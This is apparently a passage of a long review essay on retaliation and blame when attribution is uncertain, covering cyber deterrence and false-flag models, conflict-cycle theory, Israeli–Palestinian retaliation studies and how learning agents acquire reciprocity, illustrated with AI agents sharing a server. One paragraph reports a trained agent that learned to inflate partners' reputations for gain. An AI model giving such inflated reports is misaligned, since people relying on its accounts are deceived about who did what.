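| Refine a signal that already leads to retaliation | Can increase them | The cases without the refined evidence look more innocent |
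| Gain a more destructive way to retaliate | Never increases them | Every attacker has at least as much to fear |
| Gain a less destructive way to retaliate | Can increase them | An unsure defender may use it instead of the stronger one |

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and they concern only deterrence. Missing attacks that A could never attribute to anyone may help deter attackers, but A would still want to know about those attacks so it could restore its files.

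### Attacks in someone else's name

C can also frame B by deleting A's files with the script that B normally uses. Baliga and colleagues extend the model to let one attacker imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, it imitates another attacker more if that attacker is more aggressive or is easier to detect, identify or copy.

B is a good cover for C if B is aggressive, because A will readily believe that B attacked. B is also a good cover if it is easily identified, because its own attacks nearly always leave evidence that points to it, so A treats such evidence as strong. An agent with a recognisable style of work is therefore more likely to be blamed for C's attacks. But the more often C uses B's script, the more A will suspect C when it finds traces of that script, so C may do better by imitating several agents in turn.

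American authorities say Russia routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses, which fits this prediction because North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency also reports that Russian hackers used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations. Testing the prediction would require counting which countries attackers imitate and which they don't, but the false flags that have been uncovered are presumably the clumsier ones.

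A bad reputation can also help a guilty attacker avoid retaliation. In 2009, researchers at the Information Warfare Monitor traced a large infiltration of government and business networks to China, but they could not rule out that another state had worked from Chinese territory to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. China attracts imitators because it is an obvious suspect, and it can then blame them for its own attacks.

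In the model, an imitator wants only to avoid punishment. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga describes a more dangerous imitator, one who wants a war between the United States and China and so has a strong reason to stage an attack that looks Chinese. On the server, C might frame B so that A and B lock each other out and leave the processors free. Because this kind of imitator wants A to retaliate, a firm policy of retaliation would encourage the attack.

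### Deciding in advance

After an attack, the defender weighs the benefit of retaliating only against the risk of hitting an innocent party. Before an attack, it would also consider the attacks that a stricter policy could prevent. It can therefore gain by committing to a policy in advance, as armed forces do with a published doctrine and as A could do with a fixed rule in its access-control software.

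Baliga and colleagues give an example with one attacker, which has an opportunity to attack half the time. If it attacks, it gains either 1/4 or 1, with equal probability. A weak signal appears with probability 1/3 whether or not there was an attack. A strong signal appears with probability 1/2 after an attack and 1/6 otherwise. The defender gains either 1/5 or 3/5 from retaliating, with equal probability, and loses 1 if attacked.

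| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks per opportunity** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Retaliation after the weak signal** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Retaliation after the strong signal** | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Defender's average loss** | 0.43 | 0.26 |

(Baliga and colleagues print 1/4 for the attack rate with commitment. That is the rate over all periods, including the half in which no attack is possible.)

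Retaliating after the strong signal three quarters of the time raises an attacker's risk of retaliation by 3/4 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1/4, just enough to deter attacks worth 1/4. Retaliating after the weak signal deters nobody, because that signal is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. Without commitment, the defender still often retaliates after the weak signal, because attacks are so common that the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty even when the signal is uninformative. With fewer attacks, that probability drops to 25%, and retaliation is no longer worth the risk.

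Commitment always lowers every attacker's attack rate in this model, and the defender retaliates more after at least some signals. When two players had only one noisy signal each, they had to punish more often if the signal was less reliable. A defender that also has strong evidence can ignore the weak evidence.

Uncertain attribution complicates several recommendations for cyber policy. In *Cyberwar*, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake propose holding governments responsible for any attack launched from their territory. Under that rule, the government in Abu Dhabi would have been responsible for the teenagers' intrusions. The Stimson Center (2025), an American policy institute, argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve rather than technology. Baliga and colleagues agree that defenders tend to be too timid, but in their model, resolve helps only when it follows informative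 evidence. A threat does the most good against an attacker that is easy to identify and nearly undecided about attacking, so a defender should not simply reserve its threats for its most aggressive enemies.

A threat's effect also depends on whether attackers think the defender can carry it out. A state can't easily demonstrate a cyber weapon, because showing it lets others fix the vulnerability it exploits, so it can only claim to have one. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether such claims can deter anyone. Its model has one attacker and a defender that is either strong or weak. The defender tells the attacker which it is, truthfully or not, and later sees unreliable evidence of an attack.

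The defender can't always tell the truth about its strength in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every claim, one type of defender would gain by posing as the other. But an equilibrium with partly truthful claims is possible. The working paper *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019) gives an example in which strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones do so about 44% of the time. The attack rate is 71.5%, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where claims carry no information.

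The reduction comes, unexpectedly, from defenders admitting weakness. The attacker attacks only 41% of the time after such an admission, compared with about 87% after a claim of strength. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker gains little by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and sometimes not even then, so the attacker has a reason to avoid causing one.

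In another example in the working paper, signalling nearly triples the attack rate, from 26% to 72.9%, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, because more of its retaliation hits a guilty attacker and more of the attacks come when the defender is strong. Welburn and colleagues therefore ask whether deterrence should always be the goal. Perhaps it shouldn't be for a single defender, but someone running a whole server would hardly accept almost three times as many attacks to reduce one agent's average loss by 0.011.

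### What the accused does next

Baliga and colleagues explain deterrence but not feuds, because their game ends after the defender retaliates once. A defender that attacks an innocent party incurs a fixed penalty, but the innocent party can't retaliate. This matters most for their finding that more destructive retaliation always helps, because if A blames B by mistake, a more destructive attack gives B more to avenge.

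Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, come a little closer to a feud. In their "blame game", an attacker may be vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may or may not know which. Blame can mean a counterattack or a public accusation. The victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses f by blaming an invulnerable one, and loses d by doing nothing. The cost f stands for the future, including lost reputation and any revenge by the accused, while d reflects public anger at inaction. If the victim believes that the attacker is vulnerable with probability v, blaming is worth vg − (1 − v)f and doing nothing is worth −d. The victim should therefore blame when

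v > (f − d)/(g + f).

With g = 2, f = 4 and d = 1, v must be above 1/2. If public anger raises d to 3, v need only be above 1/6. Pressure to respond can thus make a victim much readier to act on the same evidence.

A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable should tolerate the attack if blaming the attacker would hurt it more than staying silent. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria stayed silent after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who had done it, but an accusation that it couldn't back up would have made it look weak. Peace requires a vulnerable attacker, because a victim's knowledge alone doesn't deter attacks. Edwards and colleagues find that a victim rarely gains by improving its own ability to attribute attacks, but they expect conflict to be less likely if both sides improve. A player that can't tell who is vulnerable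 is likely to become a victim, so it has little to lose by attacking first.

C harms A, and A blames B and strikes it if A is confident enough that B is vulnerable. B is now the victim and faces the same decision about A. If B strikes back, the three-agent feud begins. A third party or an accident can break the peace only if both A and B choose to strike, so either can prevent the feud by tolerating one blow. On the server, that agent would lose 3 points, compared with about 150 in the feud. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether states show this restraint.

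The victim may also know which computer an attack came from but not who was behind it. A large attack hit Estonia's internet in 2007. Russia was the original suspect but denied responsibility, and the authorities eventually fined an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Edwards and colleagues describe a different response to this problem. After Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for every attack from there. Hamas was vulnerable to retaliation and could restrain the smaller group, and Edwards and colleagues write that it has usually done so.

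### Groups that punish their own members

Outsiders can often tell which group a culprit belongs to but not which member it is. Fearon and Laitin (1996) observe in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* that ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight, even though individual members must sometimes cheat or injure one another. In their model, individuals from different groups meet repeatedly, and two arrangements can sustain cooperation between them.

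In a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a dispute between two people to spread quickly to the rest of both groups, and fear of this deters offences. With in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence because it correctly expects the culprit's group to find and punish the culprit. Both arrangements keep the peace as long as nobody offends, but after an offence, violence grows in a spiral equilibrium, whereas in-group policing limits punishment to the culprit.

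In the server example, suppose two firms each run ten agents, and each agent gains 2 points a round from working with the other firm's agents. Each agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of rounds, so about 18% of rounds include at least one mistake. If every mistake leads to a five-round break between the firms, the agents lose 200 points in total per break, and the firms spend nearly half their time refusing to work together. If the culprit's firm suspends only the culprit for five rounds, the culprit loses 10 points, although some partners may lose a little work too. The 10-point loss is enough to deter a deliberate deletion worth 2 points if the firm catches more than one culprit in five.

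Policing works only if the firm can trace an action to one of its own agents and is willing to punish that agent. Tracing should be easier for the firm than for outsiders because it has the agents' internal logs. But a firm that gains from its agents' deletions might not be willing to punish them unless it expects the other firm to break off cooperation, so policing may depend on the threat of a spiral. False flags are harder to deal with. If C belongs to neither firm and imitates one of the second firm's agents, the second firm will search its logs and find nobody to punish. The first firm must then decide whether the second is innocent or protecting a culprit.

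## Do human conflicts escalate when blame is uncertain?

States often face the first firm's problem, because a government that denies responsibility for some harm may or may not be telling the truth. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two accounts of how such disputes turn into wars. In the spiral account, both sides prefer peace but fear each other. Each arms or strikes to protect itself, the other takes this as proof of hostility, and the cycle ends only if one of them holds back. In the deterrence account, one side wants to gain something by force and will attack if it expects no resistance, so holding back invites the next attack. The usual examples are the summer of 1914 for the spiral account and the concessions to Hitler at Munich for deterrence.

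Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) express both accounts as games in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. Suppose A and B each get 1 from peace and 0 from open conflict, and a player who stays peaceful while the other attacks gets −1. In the spiral game, attacking a peaceful opponent earns less than peace, say 0.5, so B attacks only if it expects A to attack. In the deterrence game, attacking a peaceful opponent earns more than peace, say 2, so B attacks whenever it expects to go unpunished.

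A can't see which of these payoffs B has, and B's behaviour often fits both accounts.

| What happened | Spiral account | Deterrence account |
|---|---|---|
| **A retaliated and B struck again** | B felt threatened | A's retaliation was too weak |
| **A held back and B struck again** | B misread A's restraint | B learned that attacks cost nothing |
| **A held back and B stopped** | B had only been afraid | B is waiting for a better moment |

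Fighting gives A no evidence about whether B is frightened or aggressive, because either type hits back when A hits it. If A thought B was 10% likely to be aggressive before the exchange, it should still think so afterwards. A can learn more by holding back, but it loses a point if B is aggressive. If both have to choose at the same time, A should take that risk only if it thinks B is at most one third likely to be aggressive.

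### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of doubt. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do. Misperception is seeing its actions imperfectly. Misunderstanding is not knowing what the other side has seen or how far it trusts you. One of their examples is US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought was consistent with existing policy but China saw as a major escalation.

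The three doubts work together. Suppose each side thinks the other is 10% likely to be an aggressor who always attacks, and misreads 1% of peaceful moves as attacks. An aggressor always appears to attack, while a peaceful player appears to do so 1% of the time, so after one apparent attack the probability of facing an aggressor is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01),

or about 92%. Without the initial mistrust, the same misreading would have done no harm.

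The effect of a misreading depends on who knows about it. Suppose A and B are both peaceful, they take turns moving first, and B misreads A's first move as an attack. If A sees the misreading, A understands why B attacks in the next round and keeps making peaceful moves. Once B reads one of those moves correctly, it knows that A is not an aggressor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players who share all their signals eventually settle into peace.

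If A can't see the mistake, B's attack seems unprovoked. A considers that one of them may have misread something, but after two moves there have been only two chances for that, so A thinks B is about 85% likely to be an aggressor and fights back. B expected A to fight back whether or not A was an aggressor, so B learns nothing from this and keeps fighting. They stay in conflict permanently, although both want peace and both reason correctly.

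### Why fighting stops being evidence

Real conflicts usually end. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, explain this with a model in which people forget how the fighting began. Two groups take turns, and a new generation acts each time. It sees only the other group's last move, possibly misread. It first replies to that move and then makes an opening move of its own, to which the other group's next generation replies. With the numbers above, the model works as follows:

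1. The first generation of group A opens peacefully, because B is probably not aggressive.
2. If the next generation, in B, sees a peaceful move, it knows that A is not an aggressor. It replies peacefully and opens peacefully.
3. If it sees an attack, it is 92% sure that A is an aggressor, so it fights back and opens with an attack.
4. The following generation of A sees a real attack. It doesn't know that B was reacting to something, so it attacks too, and the fighting continues.
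5. Later generations see the fighting but not its origin. By generation t there have been t chances for a misreading, and any one of them would have led to the fighting they now see.
6. Eventually a mistake becomes a likely enough explanation that one generation tries a peaceful move, even though the other side is attacking.

If μ is the initial mistrust and π the chance of a misreading, a generation t that sees fighting believes the other group is aggressive with probability

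μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

| Generation that sees fighting | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that the other group is aggressive** | 92% | 85% | 69% | 54% | 49% |

Attacking earns 0, while a peaceful opening earns 1 if the other group replies peacefully and −1 if it doesn't, so a peaceful opening is worth trying when the chance of a peaceful reply is at least half. That chance first reaches half in generation 12. If the other group is peaceful and reads the move correctly, cooperation resumes and the generation count restarts.

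Forgetting helps end the fighting in this model. Players who remember everything know that the fighting broke out after only two moves, when a mistake was still unlikely, so their suspicion never fades. More information would also help, because a group that learned it had started the fighting would realise that the other side's attacks were no sign of aggression, and would stop. Groups do worst when they remember that the other side attacked early on but don't know what it was reacting to.

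In a version of the model where no generation knows how much time has passed, each one that sees fighting tries peace with the same probability, about 8% with these numbers, so peace returns at random times rather than on a schedule. Peace attempts also recur if people remember more than one move or carry a limited number of old grievances indefinitely. But the model assumes that peace is the best reply to peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the groups were playing a prisoner's dilemma instead, they would always defect, because nobody in the model lives long enough to be rewarded for restraint.

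Rarer misreadings don't help much, because each one becomes more convincing.

| Chance of misreading | Initial mistrust | Generations until a peace attempt | Average length of a conflict | Share of time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3 | 2.1 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 12 | 6.7 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 118 | 61 | 5.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Feuds between two tit-for-tat players also get longer as errors get rarer, but here reducing mistrust can also reduce conflict. With 10% mistrust, two peaceful groups would spend over 5% of their time fighting however rare misreadings became. Cutting mistrust to 1% removes three quarters of the conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators who only improve communication may achieve little unless they also reduce mistrust. A gesture that is hard to misread can also end the fighting. Their example is Nelson Mandela wearing the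 jersey of South Africa's rugby team, until then a symbol of apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup.

Colombia is their main historical case. Its Liberal and Conservative parties fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902, then largely kept the peace for four decades. In 1948 somebody murdered the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán. Conservatives interpreted the riots that followed in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and another civil war began. In 1957 the parties agreed to share power, and the Conservative hard-liner Laureano Gómez was one of the leaders behind the agreement. This fits the model, in which groups make peace without becoming less hard-line, but it also fits other explanations. For instance, a military coup had removed Gómez from the presidency in 1953, which gave him and the Liberals a common opponent. Fear and forgetting are enough to produce such a history in the model,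 but one country's wars can't establish that they were the cause in Colombia.

### Counting retaliation in the second intifada

Daily records of deaths allow a more direct test of whether two sides respond to each other's violence. Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, studied the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. Their data run to January 2005, by which time the violence had killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis.

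They estimated a reaction function for each side. The Israeli function predicts how many Palestinians are killed on a given day from the numbers of Israelis and Palestinians killed on each of the previous 14 days. The Palestinian function predicts how many Israelis are killed from the same numbers. Both also account for the day of the week, the length of Israel's separation barrier and the phase of the conflict. They tested for Granger causality, which means that past deaths on one side help predict deaths on the other, beyond what the other side's own past deaths predict.

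In a 2005 draft, Jaeger and Paserman found that Israeli deaths helped to predict Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse. They concluded that there was no evidence for the popular belief in tit-for-tat violence. Israel reacted predictably, while Israeli violence could not explain the pattern of Palestinian attacks. They also found little sign that either side's violence directly deterred or disabled the other. On this reading, neither of Jervis's accounts fits well, since a spiral should make Israeli deaths rise after Palestinian ones and successful deterrence should make them fall.

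Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted deaths and also the Qassam rockets that Palestinians fired from Gaza. Many rockets kill nobody, so a count of deaths alone misses much of the rocket retaliation. They also varied the time allowed for a reaction, using 4 days of Israeli deaths, 5 of Palestinian deaths and 22 of rocket fire.

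The 2008 result is fragile even when only deaths are counted. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, repeated the original analysis and then shortened the window from 14 days to 8, the length that standard statistical criteria favoured.

| | Palestinian deaths in response to Israeli deaths | Israeli deaths in response to Palestinian deaths |
|---|---|---|
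| **p-value, 14 days** | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| **p-value, 8 days** | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| **Eventual deaths per death, 14 days** | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| **The same, without counter-retaliation** | 1.32 | 0.094 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed. Testing 14 days at once when most of them don't matter can hide a real reaction. With 8 days, the evidence of Palestinian retaliation is better but still modest, since the p-value of 0.072 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The contrast between the two sides was not very sharp in Jaeger and Paserman's published estimates either. They found 2.19 Palestinian deaths per Israeli death (standard error 1.15) and 0.25 Israeli deaths per Palestinian death (standard error 0.15). Both estimates are less than two standard errors from zero.

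Golan and Rosenblatt objected in 2011 to the use of ordinary regression, which handles this data badly because on most days at least one side had no deaths. In *Reply to Golan et al*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher maintained that both sides retaliate, after allowing for differences between years. Asali and colleagues used models designed for counts with many zeros and also found evidence of retaliation by both sides.

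Overall, the evidence favours mutual retaliation, with a large difference in speed and scale. Asali and colleagues suggest that Palestinian groups responded more slowly because they were decentralised, faced severe restrictions on movement and had many of their attacks thwarted, while Israel had a single command and could strike quickly. Counts of deaths don't capture failed attempts to retaliate.

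Two sides can retaliate against each other without the conflict escalating. By the rule for proportional replies, a conflict grows only if the product of the two sides' multipliers is above 1. With the estimates in the last row of the table, one Israeli death led to 1.32 Palestinian deaths, which led to about 0.12 further Israeli deaths, so a typical exchange faded quickly. The violence lasted because new attacks kept starting for other reasons. This calculation calls for some caution because a linear model fitted to a conflict that eventually subsided will almost always show fading exchanges. It also describes an average, which could hide a few exchanges that grew, such as those of March 2002. Palestinians carried out eight deadly suicide bombings inside Israel that month, Israeli incursions killed nearly 250 Palestinians, and a large Israeli offensive followed.

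These studies are better evidence about retaliation than about uncertain blame, because both sides usually knew which side had attacked. There was more room for doubt about which Palestinian group was responsible. Jaeger and Paserman, in *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, found that Palestinian deaths followed Israeli deaths in attacks claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling party, but found no similar link for attacks claimed by Hamas, Islamic Jihad or other factions. They suspect the difference has to do with the factions' positions on a two-state solution. If so, which faction attacked affected the response, and a false claim of responsibility could have changed it.

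### Cyber disputes

Attacks on computer networks are a better test, because the attackers are often hard to identify. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) recorded publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had any, and most incidents did little damage. Later editions of the data cover more years and many more incidents, most of which did not escalate either.

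Part of the reason may be that people judge cyberattacks more leniently than other attacks. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans how they would respond to attacks carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was comparable. However, this finding is about the means of attack, not uncertainty about who was responsible, and a government facing a real attack may respond differently from members of the public considering a hypothetical one.

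More seriously, the incident records omit the cases in which blame was most uncertain. A data set of pairs of states can include an incident only once somebody has named an attacker, so it leaves out operations that nobody noticed and those that nobody could attribute. If the record blames the wrong state for an incident, the data would not show the error.

Publicity can also distort the escalation rate, making cyber conflict look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 operations provoke a harsher reply and all 50 become public, but only 190 of the other 950 do. The public record would then contain 240 operations, and 21% of them would have escalated, when the true share is 5%.

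The attackers' own choices bias the record in the other direction. Governments that fear retaliation will mostly attempt operations that they expect the victim to tolerate, so a low rate of escalation may mean that victims are patient or that attackers are careful. If attackers have been careful, the record contains few cases that show how victims would react to an unusually damaging attack.

### Can doubt keep the peace?

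Doubt about who was responsible can also give a victim a reason not to respond. Austin Carson makes this argument in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of covert military intervention. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American intelligence knew about the missions, but the US government kept quiet. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and that publicity would have made it harder for American leaders to resist demands to widen it.

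The American government had no doubt about who was to blame, however, even though the public did. Secrecy let leaders act on what they knew without having to satisfy people who would have demanded revenge. The same pressure for revenge makes a victim readier to strike on weak evidence in the blame game of Edwards and colleagues. By contrast, a victim that doesn't know who the attacker was may hold back, but it may also hit somebody who did nothing.

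Ambiguity also protects the attacker, so restraint after one incident may lead to more incidents. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence game illustrates this with a single suspect (with several, A must also work out whom to blame). Suppose B gets 2 from an unpunished attack and −1 if A punishes it when it hasn't attacked, and the other payoffs are as before. If A misreads 1% of peaceful moves as attacks, B attacks in 0.5% of rounds and A retaliates in about 0.8%. If A misreads 5%, these rates rise to 2.4% and about 3.9%. In both cases, two thirds of the retaliation hits B when it hasn't attacked. More doubt leads to more attacks and more retaliation in this game, the reverse of Carson's case.

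The two results differ because the American government in Korea preferred to overlook the Soviet pilots if it could do so without embarrassment, whereas A in the deterrence game prefers to punish an attack when it is sure enough that one happened. So doubt is most likely to prevent escalation when the victim can tolerate the harm, cares more about avoiding a wider fight than about punishing the culprit, and would face pressure to respond if the doubt were removed.

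How much of this applies to software agents depends partly on how people build them. Agents that start each session fresh are in much the same position as the generations in the conflict-cycle model. Unlike those generations, though, an agent that simply copies the last move doesn't estimate how likely it is that a mistake started the fighting, so it would keep fighting long after the fighting had stopped being good evidence that the other side was hostile. A complete log that both agents can read would bring them closer to the case of shared signals, in which peaceful players always return to peace.

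An AI agent has no voters to answer to, which removes one cause of escalation but also much of the value of keeping an attack quiet. It also has no reason to fear a wider conflict unless its designers give it one, and that fear is probably what restrains governments most. Simulated crises in which language models play governments test some of these differences more directly.

Attackers' care in choosing operations may be the part of human conflict least likely to carry over to AI agents. A government that wants to avoid a war can choose an operation that its rival will tolerate, but no one chooses how much damage an accident does. A cleanup script that matches too many files may delete forty old logs or the only copy of a customer database, regardless of what the victim will tolerate.

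## Do learning algorithms acquire reciprocity that survives error?

A programmer can write a forgiving rule directly into an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find its own rule by trying actions and gradually shifting towards those that have earned more reward. Many such agents never become reciprocal, so learning reciprocity is the first difficulty and maintaining it despite errors is the second.

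### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner adjusts its own behaviour and treats its partner as part of the environment. Without memory of earlier rounds, it can't reciprocate, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that such players can sustain only mutual defection. One bit of memory is enough to play tit-for-tat, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

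Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. The player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Its reciprocity is r = p − q, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores its partner's moves. If player A cooperates once more, it loses c now and raises its partner B's chance of cooperating in the next round by B's reciprocity r, which is worth br to A. So A gains by cooperating more only if r is above c/b.

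In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive this condition and simulate 2,500 learners with c/b = 1/2 and an error rate of 0.1%. Each agent repeatedly changes its p and q in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest. The agents start with random strategies, so their average reciprocity is zero and they learn to cooperate less. Forgiveness, q, soon falls to its minimum.

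Agents that all learn at the same rate end up always defecting, while agents whose learning rates vary widely end up playing generous tit-for-tat and forgiving just under half of all defections, which is the safe limit for patient players in this game. Slow learners sustain cooperation because they still answer most cooperation with cooperation after forgiveness has disappeared, so other agents can gain by cooperating with them. A few such partners can be enough. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, an unforgiving agent with a reciprocity of 0.9 is pulled towards cooperation about 42 times as hard by one partner like itself as it is pulled away by one permanent defector.

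Many experiments use Q-learning instead. A Q-learner keeps a table of what it expects to earn from each action in each situation, and corrects an entry whenever it tries that action. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how two Q-learners can get trapped in defection. When its partner mostly defects, a learner that occasionally tries cooperating earns less, so it keeps defecting. More experimentation helps them escape, but it also disrupts cooperation once they reach it. However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two copies of a Q-learner can move from always defecting to Pavlov, which recovers from errors.

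Errors can help a learner discover how its partner behaves. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a Q-learner played against a grim-trigger partner that made the wrong move 1% of the time. The learner learned grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.9 and learned to always defect with 0.2. Without errors it learned grim trigger in both cases, although defecting would have been better with the 0.2 discount factor. The partner's errors kept restoring cooperation, which gave the learner enough experience of cooperation to estimate its value.

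Knowing a partner's identity can reduce cooperation. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) let learners choose their partners. When learners remembered only one round, telling them who their partner was sharply lowered mutual cooperation, to under 30%, perhaps because a learner that distinguishes its partners has less experience with each.

### Reciprocity by design and by foresight

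In a video game or on a server, no single move counts as cooperation, so an agent can't simply copy its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by building reciprocity into the agent. Their approximate Markov tit-for-tat starts from two learned policies, one trained to maximise the agent's own reward and the other to maximise the players' combined reward. When the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent estimates the partner's gain and adds it to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain, then cooperates again. The threshold gives some protection against small errors, but the agent has to see what its partner does.

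Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, instead got agents to learn reciprocity. An independent learner maximises what it would earn against B as B is now, whereas an agent using their method, LOLA, maximises what it would earn after B has taken one learning step in response. By the condition above, B will learn to cooperate if the agent raises its own reciprocity past c/b, and a LOLA agent takes that benefit into account. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, with a high probability of copying the partner's last move.

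The result depends on how much learning each agent expects from the other. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) ran 100 experiments for each of several expected learning rates. Agents that expected far less learning than took place ended up always defecting, while those that expected about three times as much as took place almost always cooperated. When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. A learned tit-for-tat strategy is also fragile if players make errors.

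Later methods drop some of LOLA's assumptions. M-FOS (2022) learns to influence its partner's learning without a model of how the partner learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS rediscovered a solution that game theorists had only recently found in work on strategies that can dominate an adapting opponent. An agent can therefore influence its partner's learning to exploit the partner as well as to cooperate.

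Advantage Alignment, published by Duque and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to the problem of hidden actions. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it works with more than two agents and in games that each agent only partly observes. This does not establish that the agents can recover from mistaken retaliation.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) trains an agent that also spreads gossip about its partners. In one prisoner's dilemma test, some partners always defected, while others cooperated if the agent gave them a good enough reputation. The agent averaged 2.47 points a round, partly because it learned to inflate the reputations of the partners that would cooperate in return. Reports from an agent trained this way would be poor evidence of who did what.

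### Judging a partner by results

An agent that can't see its partner's actions can still see its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that relies only on its rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. The threshold lies between what it would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector.

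In the usual prisoner's dilemma these amounts are 3 and 0. If A puts a weight of 0.2 on the lower one, its threshold is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. One defection by B in the first five rounds triggers retaliation because it brings A's average to 2.4 or less. After 1,000 rounds of cooperation, B could defect in about 250 rounds in a row before A's average fell to 2.4. A long record of cooperation therefore protects B equally from punishment for accidental and hostile defections.

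Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the rule works in the long run for a large class of games. A partner who always cooperates gets the full payoff from cooperation, and one who keeps the agent's average payoff below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The partner can also end a punishment early by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize". Unlike contrite tit-for-tat, this doesn't require the players to agree on who was at fault.

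The agent was tested in a game called Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperator leaves the young fish for its partner. To set the threshold, the program simulates many games between cooperators, takes the 10th-percentile total and lowers it slightly. The agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

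Luck misleads the agent when harm is rare but large. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the two do best together if nobody scores. In a risky version, the other player instead loses 20 points with a probability of 10%, which is the same average loss. A defector can then score five times and still have a 59% chance of having cost its partner nothing. These are the results for games of 1,000 steps, with approximate Markov tit-for-tat for comparison:

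| | Judging by results, ordinary Pong | Judging by results, risky Pong | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, ordinary | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score against a copy** | 0 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
| **Score against a defector, compared with defecting too** | −4.6 | −12.2 | −5.2 | −3.1 |
| **Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting** | 3.3 | −5.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

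In the risky game, the partner of an agent that judged actions by their results scored 5.7 points higher by defecting than by cooperating. The partner of approximate Markov tit-for-tat still scored higher by cooperating, because that algorithm evaluates an action by its expected effect rather than its actual result.

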